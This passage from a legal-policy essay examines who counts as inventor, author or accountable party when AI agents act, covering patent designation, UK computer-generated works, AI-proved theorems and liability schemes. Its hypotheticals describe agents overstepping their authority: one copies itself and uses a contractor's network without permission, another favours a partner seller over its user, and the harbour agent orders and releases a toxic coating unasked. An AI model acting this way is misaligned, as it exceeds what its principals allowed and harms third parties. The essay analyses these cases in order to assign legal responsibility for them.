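In 2024 Köllner expected other European countries to follow Germany if applicants made suitable requests. The Swiss court accepted Thaler as the inventor in 2025, after considering more than a prompt, but the British and European offices refused.

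### An office that does not check

The European Patent Office, which examines applications for most of Europe, has a rule that it does not verify whether a designation of the inventor is accurate. In its own proceedings, it also treats the applicant as entitled to the patent. People who think an applicant took their invention have to go to a national court.

There are good practical reasons for this. An examiner can compare a coating with earlier coatings by reading documents, but can't easily find out which of two chemists suggested the compound at a meeting three years ago. Most applications also involve no dispute about who the inventors are.

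The EPO checks whether the form names a human. In J 8/20, its Legal Board of Appeal rejected DABUS as an inventor because an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. The board added that it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a device from naming himself as inventor. If Thaler had written his own name in 2018 and not mentioned DABUS, the EPO would have had no reason to question the form. It refused his later forms because he had contradicted himself.

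An applicant who understands this has an unfortunate incentive to say as little as possible about the AI. Germany's acceptance of Thaler's note reduces that incentive somewhat. European law still limits who can be an inventor, even though the EPO does not check who contributed. The EPO leaves that question to the national courts, where it may never come up.

### The person who made the arrangements

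Under the UK's rule on computer-generated works, courts do not assess creativity, but the author must still have done something. The English High Court decided the main case, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, in 2006. Nova made an arcade game based on pool and claimed copyright in the pictures shown on screen during play. The player decided where to aim and how hard to hit the ball, so each game produced a different series of pictures.

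The judge held that the player was not the author of the pictures, because he had only played the game, contributing no artistic skill and making none of the necessary arrangements. If the pictures were computer-generated works, their author was Nova's Mr Jones, who had designed the game's appearance, devised its rules and written the program.

This is hard to apply to an AI agent. Suppose the agent in the hull-coating example writes a long illustrated report on its formulas. Like Jones, the agent's developers wrote the program, but they did not know about this report or decide what would be in it. A asked for the work, which is more than playing a game somebody else designed, though perhaps not much more. The shipping company chose the agent, paid for it and gave it access to databases and software. The word "arrangements" suits an organiser, as it does in the Act's rule on who counts as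 the producer of a film, so the company probably has the best claim. D and E have no claim because they arranged nothing.

Parliament limited the fiction in two ways. Copyright in a computer-generated work lasts 50 years from the end of the year it was made, while copyright in an ordinary book lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The person who made the arrangements also lacks an author's usual moral rights to be identified and to object to derogatory treatment of the work. The Act therefore gives this person an economic right without most of the honour that goes with authorship. A German inventor's designation does nearly the opposite, because one of its important purposes is to honour the inventor. This is one reason the same minimal contribution seems more acceptable under the British rule than under the German one.

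The British rule has its own problem because copyright requires originality, which courts now look for in an author's free and creative choices. If a work has no human author, it is hard to see whose choices these could be, and a court might decide that hardly any computer-generated work qualifies.

The UK may abolish the rule. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government said it would prefer to do so unless it saw evidence that the rule was useful. A government report in March 2026 proposed removing the protection for works without a human author, while people who use AI as an aid would keep their copyright. The rule was still in force in spring 2026, and abolishing it would take legislation. Abolition would bring the UK closer to the US position that nobody owns the copyright in a work that a machine produced by itself.

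### Fortress Iron and the missing inventor

American courts take wrong names on patents seriously. Fortress Iron, a company that designs railings and fences, owned two patents on panels of vertical cable railing. According to the law firm Schwabe's note on the case, *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026), Fortress's owner had the idea for a type of railing in 2013 and developed it with an employee and a Chinese supplier. Two people on the Chinese side, Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, also contributed, but the patents did not name them.

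Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringement. Steptoe's *Federal Circuit Holds AIA Patents Invalid for Incorrect Inventorship* explains that Digger pointed out the omissions and Fortress admitted it had left the two men off by accident. US law allows the owner to correct such mistakes, and a mistake that can be corrected does not invalidate the patent. But before a court orders a correction, everyone the statute calls a "party concerned" must receive notice and a chance to be heard. Fortress could not locate one of the two men.

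Fortress asked the court to correct the patents anyway. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit refused, holding that an omitted co-inventor is a party concerned. Schmitz (2026) explains in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* that if nobody can give that person notice, the inventorship stays wrong and the patent is invalid. Fortress lost both patents and its lawsuit. Judge Lourie, who had dissented in part in the AZT case, wrote that a patent is invalid if it "incorrectly lists its inventors and cannot be correct according to law" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit*, 2026).

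This is a severe penalty for an honest mistake, especially since nobody accused Fortress of stealing the design. It exists because a joint inventor is by default a part-owner of the patent, as Choi was in the trocar case, so a court that changes the list of inventors also affects people's property. Digger benefited from the missing man's rights even though it had no claim to the invention.

Naming the wrong inventors can still invalidate a patent, even though Congress has dropped the Patent Act's express originality clause. The Fortress patents came under the newer rules and were held invalid for that reason.

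Nobody in *Fortress Iron* had falsely claimed to be an inventor, so the case does not directly cover E. However, the statute on corrections also applies to people named by mistake. If a chemist at the shipping company had conceived the coating, the company could ask to replace E with the chemist. But if an agent had found the whole formula and no human conceived it, there would be no correct name to put in, because *Thaler v. Vidal* held that inventors must be human. The patent should then be invalid by Lourie's reasoning, though no appeal court has yet applied that reasoning to a case of this kind.

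Until somebody challenged the patent and proved that E had conceived nothing, the company could demand royalties and sue competitors, many of which would rather pay than investigate. E could also face a fine or up to five years in prison if the inventor's oath was wilfully false.

Proof that E conceived nothing would not establish that the agent conceived the coating, because the idea might have come from a person nobody mentioned. The company could still use the coating and would lose only the power to keep others from using it.

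### Who signs a proof?

Mathematicians have had to decide these questions with little help from the law. A theorem cannot be patented, and copyright protects only the wording of a proof, so putting a name on a paper gives nobody control over the result. But it does affect careers and reputations, and readers use the name to know whom to ask about an error. AI agents now prove important theorems, and mathematicians have not agreed on whose names should appear on the papers.

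On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted two papers on class groups. Whole numbers can be split into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems, and a class group measures how badly. The main paper proves a case of a prediction that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984, namely that a certain part of these groups has an average size of exactly 2. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the lab credits the initial discovery and the later advances to Cogentic, a system of AI agents, working under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Pagano also used a second mathematical agent, Aletheia 2.

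How much credit Pagano deserves depends on what "guidance" involved. If he told the agents which earlier method to generalise and where it would break down, he supplied part of the proof. If he chose the problem and encouraged the agents to continue, he did roughly what A did, though choosing an important problem that is within reach takes far more expertise than wanting a clean hull. By analogy with patent law, he would qualify only if he had the central idea of the proof, but DeepMind's description suggests that the agents found it. He would much more easily meet the German standard, since expert guidance may well have substantially influenced the overall success.

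A week earlier, Google had posted six other papers by Cogentic. 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that the system worked from the original problem statements with no human mathematician involved. Any mathematician who signed those papers would be in E's position.

A company can also list itself as the author. In May 2026 OpenAI published its disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about points in a plane, with "OpenAI" as the only author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), when a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck objected that the result was an achievement of the whole company. He did not want to single out the people at the end of the process.

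A company listed as the author can correct the paper, answer letters and suffer damage to its reputation. But its name covers the engineers, the person who typed the prompt and the model itself, so readers learn very little about who thought of what. Listing the model as the author would show more about where the proof came from, but nobody could hold the model to account for it. This is why most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, in refusing to accept AI tools as authors.

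In February 2026, four physicists published a paper with Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which they had used extensively. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, describe how people then presented this as the first time an AI tool had been listed as an author. Whatever Weil himself did for the paper, the words "on behalf of" mean that a human is credited for a machine's contribution. This is nominal designation, but it is openly labelled, so at least readers aren't deceived.

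The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves authorship for humans. It treats AI as a tool and holds researchers fully responsible for their work, including giving proper credit. Researchers should also disclose which AI tools, prompts and methods they used, according to Leiden University (2026). More than 2,300 people had signed it by the end of June.

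Several mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes be its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, by one of the people who wrote the declaration, concedes that human authorship does not follow logically from a universal concept of an author, and defends it as a political position about what mathematics should be for. This defence is more candid than saying that the machine is only a tool. It also means that evidence about what the agents did can't refute the position, much as proof that nobody wrote a computer-generated work can't defeat the British rule.

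Human authorship works well when a mathematician has used an agent to help with an argument. For the six Cogentic papers, the declaration leaves two unattractive options: finding a human to sign for work they didn't do, or publishing without an author. Disclosure makes the first option less bad, because a reader who sees that one person signed and that agents produced every step will not be misled about who had the ideas.

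It might seem reasonable to let people sign a proof if they can answer for it. In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) argues that an author need not be the sole origin of a text but must be able to answer for it. He worries about AI only where it weakens people's ability to understand, evaluate and redirect the work. To answer for the Cohen–Lenstra paper, someone would have to follow a long and difficult argument well enough to explain it and deal with objections, which few people in the world could do.

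A lecturer who knows every step of a famous proof can answer for it without having discovered it. Being able to answer for a result is therefore a good test of whether someone can vouch for it, but a poor test of whether they should get credit for finding it. Mathematicians have usually both found and vouched for the proofs they publish, so a single list of names was enough. When an agent finds the proof and a person vouches for it, readers can't tell who did which from a single list without an explanation.

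Many mathematicians already acknowledge AI use in their papers. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that the proportion of new mathematics papers doing so rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The real proportions are probably higher, because these figures count only what people chose to disclose. An acknowledgement lets human authors take responsibility for a paper without claiming all of its ideas.

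Checking a proof by computer doesn't establish who deserves credit for it. OpenAI's agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz as saying that such a check "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". She was commenting on a dispute between people. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that Bubeck proposed he write up the result as sole author and leave out Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. This is Buckmaster's account of a private conversation. A list of names can also be wrong because it omits a human, as in *Fortress Iron*, and human contributors can object in a way that Cogentic can't.

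Mathematicians can settle by convention who signs an agent's proof, because a misleading name on a theorem doesn't stop anyone from using it. A false name on a patent can stop people from using the invention, so there is more reason to insist on a real contribution from a patent's inventor than from the person who signs the proof, provided that the paper says plainly what the agent did.

### E's name on the form

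E is not the inventor of the coating in any of these systems. The US patent would be invalid if someone proved that E had conceived nothing. The German and European offices would probably accept the form because they don't check it. But E did nothing that could substantially influence the invention's success, so E fails even Köllner's version of the test. E also arranged nothing, so E couldn't own the copyright in the agent's report under the British rule. The company might get its patent by naming E and keeping quiet, but that would be a false statement rather than a legal fiction. A law could still make E answer for the poisoned harbour by designating E as the responsible person, but it would have to do so without pretending that E had controlled the agent.

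## Proposals for making someone accountable for an agent's actions

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several ways of making people accountable for what AI agents do. Some proposals require only that a name be recorded before the agent starts work. Others automatically attribute the agent's acts to its user or owner, regardless of what that person did. Both are kinds of nominal designation. The rest base accountability on what someone did or could have prevented, so they are closer to a substantive-contribution test for harm.

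Little of this is settled law. The research review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal governance framework written specifically for agents, which Singapore released in January 2026.

### An owner or guardian for every agent

The simplest proposal is to require every agent to have an owner or guardian on record. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. An owner has rights over the agent, including the right to sell, change or destroy it, and is responsible for it as for other property. A guardian manages the agent's affairs for the agent's benefit, as a board of directors does for a company, and the agent becomes a legal person in a limited sense. Ownership seems the better model for preventing harm, because a guardian's duty is to the agent rather than to the public.

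Leibo and colleagues find both versions attractive at first but insufficient. One reason is that owners and guardians may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. This problem arises after the law has identified the person, and a legislature could solve it by ruling out that argument. Their other reason is harder to answer. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner dies, and a living owner can hide behind anonymous companies. In either case, the register doesn't lead to a person who can be held accountable.

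For agents without an owner, Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from maritime law. Shipowners are often far away and hard to sue, so a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim if the owner doesn't appear. A court could seize an ownerless agent's money or shut down its software. They also mention the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to do business with. The fund capped what the owner might have to pay. The modern equivalent would be an account or an insurance policy for each agent.

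Unlike a ship, an agent can copy itself and continue operating under a new name. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose that agents register before they can do business, and that the few companies supplying the underlying models refuse to serve unregistered agents. This might work for agents that depend on those companies, but it would be less effective for agents running on models that anyone can download.

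### Tying each act to a person

A register of owners doesn't help if nobody knows which agent did the damage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030, in which a phone assistant offers to speed up a family's internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, which bring in more agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

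Arbel and colleagues call the task of linking every act to a human principal "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules that make banks find out who their customers are. They expect even honest people to resist it, since a link to an agent can only expose them to liability. Their solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents run and people own. It would work like this:

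1. The owners register the A-corp and disclose their names.
2. They give a managing agent a secret digital key that allows it to act for the A-corp.
3. The managing agent issues narrower permissions to other agents. One might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.
4. Banks and suppliers check the permission before they deal with an agent, and the signature on each act leads back to the A-corp and from there to its owners.

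The law would treat everything done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not defend itself by arguing that one of its agents had exceeded its authority.

Arbel and colleagues would give the identified owners of an A-corp limited liability, so that the owners normally lose only what they have invested. A court could impose liability beyond that if the owners had given the A-corp too little money, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves, or if someone had been negligent in creating the AI. Arbel and colleagues argue that making a person pay for harm that nobody could practically have prevented deters nothing and may seem unfair.

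They also want the law to deter the agents themselves. They point out that if a supermarket employee goes on a killing spree, it would be perverse to punish only the supermarket. An A-corp that has to pay damages loses money it could have spent on computing power, so the agents running it have a reason to be careful, whether or not they are conscious. This assumes that agents plan around losses much as companies do, and that badly run A-corps go out of business before they do too much damage. But a single agent can poison a harbour long before competition drives its A-corp out of business.

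Another proposal adds legal terms to the register. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose tying each agent to one or more identified people or companies, having software check the relevant legal terms whenever the agent acts, and making its authority revocable. They note that existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to open a file or use a service, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They also believe that agents are already at work inside most organisations without approval. Employees who hide agents from their employers are unlikely to list them on a public register.

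### Vicarious and strict liability

Another approach is to do without the register and use a general rule to decide who is accountable. The oldest such rule is vicarious liability, under which the courier firm would pay for its driver's accident. The victim usually has to show that the driver was careless and was doing his job at the time.

The first of these is hard to apply to an AI agent. In law, an agent can't be careless, because it isn't a person and owes nobody a duty of care. Read strictly, the rule therefore doesn't make the company liable, since the agent has committed no wrong. A court could instead ask whether the same conduct would have been careless in a human employee, but that would extend the rule by analogy.

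Strict liability avoids the difficulty because it makes someone pay for a certain kind of harm even if everyone took reasonable care. It applies, for example, to people who blast rock or keep wild animals. Manufacturers are strictly liable for injuries from some defective products, but *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reports that US courts have often refused to treat software as a product. It describes a partial exception in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed a product claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead because it concerned the chatbot's design. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, though the victim must still show a defect.

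Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for whoever deploys an agent as an open question. They warn that if companies can't manage and insure the risk, its size will discourage them from using agents. That is a fair worry for a small firm that one bad purchase could ruin. But without strict liability the risk is just as large, and more of the cost falls on people such as the fishermen in the harbour, who didn't choose to use the agent and are less able to insure against it.

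### Why software is not a legal agent

The word "agent" has a more specific meaning in law than in the phrase "AI agent". *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a legal agency exists when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent must then put the principal's interests first.

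Software cannot consent to act as someone's legal agent. A program that prints "I'd be happy to help" takes on no duty, because it is not a legal person. Consent matters because it helps justify the burdens that agency law places on human agents. If you authorise someone to spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight and they spend $150, they may owe you the extra $50. A shopping bot that overspends has no such liability. Riedl and Desai mention one that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

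Loyalty raises a similar problem. In another of their examples, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the bot finds it at $425 and at $450. It buys the $450 one because the company behind the bot has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, but the bot has no such duty, and the user may never find out about the cheaper offer.

Agency law still offers one useful idea. A human agent may do whatever they reasonably believe the task requires, even if the principal didn't mention it. Someone asked to recommend a coating could reasonably order a small sample but not book a shipyard. A court could use the same standard to decide what a user had authorised software to do, without treating the software as having agreed to anything.

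### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

A statute can assign a machine's acts directly to a person. In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force in a country until that country enacts it. The published text (UNCITRAL, 2025) covers any computer system that can act without requiring human review or intervention, including systems whose behaviour is not fully predictable.

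Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they have no such agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. That person can't avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. Article 10 adds that, unless another law provides otherwise, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a failure to comply with a legal rule.

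Article 8 limits this by preventing the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. If a shipping company's agent orders ten thousand tonnes of hull coating for one ship, a supplier who can see that this is absurd shouldn't be able to hold the company to the order. The company is still bound by an order that is merely unwise.

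The rule makes sense for contracts because suppliers need to know whether an order counts before they fill it, and they can't inspect the buyer's prompts. But the UNCITRAL text applies only to forming and performing contracts, and Article 7 leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other laws. The rule is more a way to establish whose act an order was than to judge who behaved badly.

Other bodies are building on it. The European Law Institute adopted rules on digital assistants in consumer contracts in 2025. In May 2026, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) were still drafting standard terms for businesses, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

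### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, goes beyond contracts but does less than its supporters suggest. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about foreseeability, causation and other people's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows all three.

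Under AB 316, a company may not argue that the agent caused the harm on its own, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Lawyers will often use the same evidence for both arguments. The permitted one depends on what people could have known, so a careless company should lose it. AB 316 therefore removes one defense but does not assign responsibility for the harm to anybody.

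The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument that the statute forbids. It gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The statute may still save time, because companies will have more reason to try the argument as their agents do more without being asked.

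### Reading fault from the agent's design

*Operational Agency* proposes that a court examine the agent to find out what the people behind it did. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction, in which the court treats the agent as if it had aims and foresight, but only to identify the humans whose choices gave it those features. Their earlier proposal, functional equivalence, was for cases in which nobody can separate the human's contribution from the machine's. *Operational Agency* avoids some of that difficulty, because a court can find out who ignored a warning without knowing whose idea something was.

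Courts would look at three features of the agent:

- *What it was built to pursue.* This is evidence of what its makers wanted. If a developer rewards an agent for getting around copyright protection, that suggests an intention to infringe. An instruction to maximise users' engagement at all costs points to recklessness or negligence instead.
- *What it could predict.* If the agent's own logs flagged a danger, its developer can hardly call the danger unforeseeable.
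- *What safeguards it had.* Leaving out a reasonable precaution is evidence of carelessness.

Mukherjee and Chang judge safeguards by a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Omitting a precaution is careless when B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost $5,000 a year to have a chemist approve anything the agent wants to put into water. If there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $2 million spill, the expected loss is $20,000, and leaving the chemist out is careless. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $2,000 and the omission is reasonable. This assumes that the chemist would always prevent the spill.

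When several agents are involved, the court would draw a diagram linking them to the people and companies behind them, and judge how much each link matters. Mukherjee and Chang try this on RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government accuses the company of using the software to fix prices. It alleges that competing landlords supplied private data about rents and occupancy, that the software used this data to recommend higher rents, and that landlords had to justify departing from a recommendation. Mukherjee and Chang therefore give heavy weight to the link between RealPage and its software. In November 2025 a court gave preliminary approval to settlements in which 27 landlords would pay renters $141.8 million, though a settlement doesn't prove the accusation.

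A user's fault depends on what they knew, or could have found out, about the agent's risks. A person who exploits a known weakness to do harm is at fault. If someone deliberately defeats good safeguards, the developer may not be at fault, unless it should have expected that kind of misuse. If the safeguards were sound and neither a reasonable inquiry nor the agent's own predictions would have revealed the danger, nobody is at fault and the victim bears the loss.

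The second feature needs a limit, because Mukherjee and Chang would count knowledge contained in the training data as well as warnings in the logs. A model trained on much of the public internet has processed descriptions of nearly every kind of accident, so on a generous reading almost any harm would be foreseeable, which would in effect bring back strict liability. Mukherjee and Chang leave the limit to the courts, but it would be safer to count only warnings that the agent produced or that ordinary testing would have revealed.

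Logs also create a bad incentive. If recording a risk makes a company look guilty, its lawyers may prefer an agent that records less. A legal duty to keep logs would help, as would a rule that treats missing logs as evidence against the company.

In a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026, California accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Blycha and colleagues, the lawsuit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. Because the state's claim is based on what the company failed to do, the state doesn't need to prove that anyone at OpenAI ordered an attack.

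### The officer who could have prevented it

American food law has a harsher test for senior executives. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats and mice in one of its warehouses in 1970 and in another in 1971. When they went back in 1972, they still found signs of rodents. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted, but a jury convicted him personally, and he was fined $250.

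The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. They didn't have to show that he knew about the rodents or had done anything to bring them in. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The Court also noted that the earlier warehouse had given him reason to doubt the subordinates he relied on.

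This doctrine applies to food and drugs, but a legislature could write a similar rule for AI agents. Its main advantage is that a job title isn't enough to make someone responsible. E's name on a form would not make E a responsible officer, because E had no power over the agent. D had the power to refuse each request, but so did the manager who designed D's job, who could also have reduced the number of requests or taken away the purchasing account.

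The doctrine is hard on officers who have a lot of authority and little information. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an egg company after a salmonella outbreak, though prosecutors had no evidence that the executives knew the eggs were contaminated. People can reasonably disagree about whether somebody should go to prison without such evidence. A fine of Park's size is much easier to defend, and a duty to compensate the victims is easier still.

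### Drivers and overseers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases responsibility on what a person can realistically do. Each self-driving car must have a company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, that answers for how the car drives itself. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to do the job. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. That protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other things, such as insurance. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

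This protects people from becoming a moral crumple zone, at least in the criminal courts. By contrast, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge wasn't absurd, since the driver had been distracted from the job of watching the road. But it is unrealistic to tell people that a car drives itself and then expect them to watch it as if it didn't, and the British Act takes account of this.

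The EU's AI Act instead tries to make supervision real. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The systems must allow the overseer to understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most such uses.

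The Act would probably not cover the hull-coating agent, because it isn't obviously a high-risk system. If it did, the company would have had to give D the time and training to judge the requests, and would have breached the Act by appointing E. But even a trained person with full authority can click "approve" without reading. The Act also gives victims no right to compensation, and in 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability.

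### Four questions

| | Does it always find someone? | Is it fair to that person? | Can a straw person defeat it? | Does it reward care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming someone in advance | Yes, for registered agents whose owner still exists | Only if the person agreed and has some control, or is merely asked to pay | Easily, unless the law requires money or insurance | Not by itself |
| Assigning the agent's acts by rule | Usually, if someone can identify the user or owner | Fair as a way of sharing out costs, unfair as a form of blame | Sometimes, through a company with no assets | Strict liability does, because careful companies pay for fewer accidents |
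| Asking what the person did or could have prevented | No. Some harms are nobody's fault | Usually, if the test takes account of the person's real power | Rarely, since a straw person did nothing | Yes, but mainly care that a court can see |

A straw person is someone like E, whom a company puts forward so that nobody looks for the people who made the decisions. Disclosure alone doesn't solve this. Arbel and colleagues would require an A-corp's owners to be identifiable and would let courts reach an owner's personal assets when the A-corp has too little money, but an identifiable owner can have no assets. Britain deals with the problem more directly by demanding that the responsible company have good financial standing.

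Strict liability can reward care even though the court never asks whether the company was careful. A company that must pay for any harm its agent causes has a reason to do Hand's calculation itself, weighing the cost of each precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent, and it can consider precautions that no judge would think of. It also has a reason to use an agent less often when even a careful one is too dangerous. A fault test gives it less reason to cut back, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing however often it runs the agent.

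A company can also use a straw person to get around a test of fault. It can assign supervision to a junior employee who can't realistically refuse anything, then blame that employee for failing. This is why *Park*'s focus on real authority is valuable.

### The best case for a name on a form

Victims have good reasons to want nominal designation, though people who want accountability to depend on control tend to dislike it. The fishermen who can't work in the poisoned harbour need somebody to sue, and they need the money before their savings run out. They can't see the agent's logs or afford experts to interpret them. Under a pure test of fault, the company's best strategy may be to argue about foreseeability until the fishermen give up.

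A clear rule also makes insurance easier, because an insurer can't price a risk until it knows whose risk it is. Britain already has such a rule for self-driving cars, under a 2018 Act. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer normally has to compensate the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to wait for a carmaker and a software supplier to settle who was at fault.

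Naming people before anything goes wrong also has some merit. A person who knows they will have to pay may insist on insurance, better safeguards or the power to shut the agent down, or may refuse the role. E might have asked useful questions if E had known about the form.

It can be fair to make someone pay for harm that wasn't their fault. A car insurer pays for a crash because it took a premium to do so. But it would be unfair to fire the insurer's clerk for dangerous driving or take away the clerk's licence. If a law holds a designated person accountable regardless of what they did, it can reasonably make them pay, within limits they could insure against, but it shouldn't punish or disgrace them on that basis.

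The distinction also limits what we can learn from a payment. If the insurer compensates the fishermen and the matter ends there, nobody finds out that D was approving requests without reading them. The company will probably use the same arrangement for its next agent. Higher premiums may eventually force a change, but only if the insurer looks at how the company supervises its agents. The German ruling on Thaler made a similar compromise in patent law, since his name allowed the application to proceed without establishing who had invented anything.

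A good system could make a named party responsible for paying victims and use a separate inquiry to decide who deserves blame. The named party should be able to afford the damages or have insurance to cover them. For a shipping company's agent, that party is normally the company.

### The harbour under three proposals

Suppose the shipping company ran its agent through an A-corp that it funded with $200,000, and that cleaning the harbour and compensating the fishermen costs $3 million. The order for the coating and the shipyard booking both carry the A-corp's credentials, so the fishermen quickly find the owner. They get the $200,000, but to recover the rest they have to show that the company underfunded the A-corp for the risks it ran or was careless in some other way. If the company had made E the registered owner, they would have found E just as quickly and probably got no more than the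 $200,000. The permissions might have been more useful than the register, because an agent allowed to read databases but not to spend money could only have recommended the coating.

Under the Model Law, the company is probably the agent's user, because the people who worked with the agent were acting for the company. It must therefore honour the order and the booking, though nobody asked for either. It could refuse them only if it could not reasonably have expected them and the supplier and the shipyard knew, or should have known, that it didn't expect them. This doesn't help the fishermen, who have no contract with anyone involved. They would need another rule, such as strict liability for companies that run agents. The company would then have to pay without anyone having to show which of its employees, if any, had been careless.

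Operational Agency would take longer and might end with nobody paying. The agent's goal was to keep growth off hulls, which is no evidence that anyone wanted to poison the water. The court would then check the logs. If the agent had noted that the compound was toxic to fish and booked the shipyard anyway, the company could have seen the warning, and perhaps the developer could have too. The court would ask why an agent that could spend money and release chemicals had no safeguard except an "approve" button, and whether a chemist's check would have cost less than the expected damage. It would hold D's approvals against D, and hold the way D's work was organised against the company. It would consider the roles of B and C only if they had ignored signs that the repellent would seep out.

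If the logs contained no warning, and neither careful testing nor a competent chemist would have predicted the seepage, the court would find no fault and the fishermen would bear the whole loss. E would not appear on the court's diagram, because E made no choice that affected the agent.
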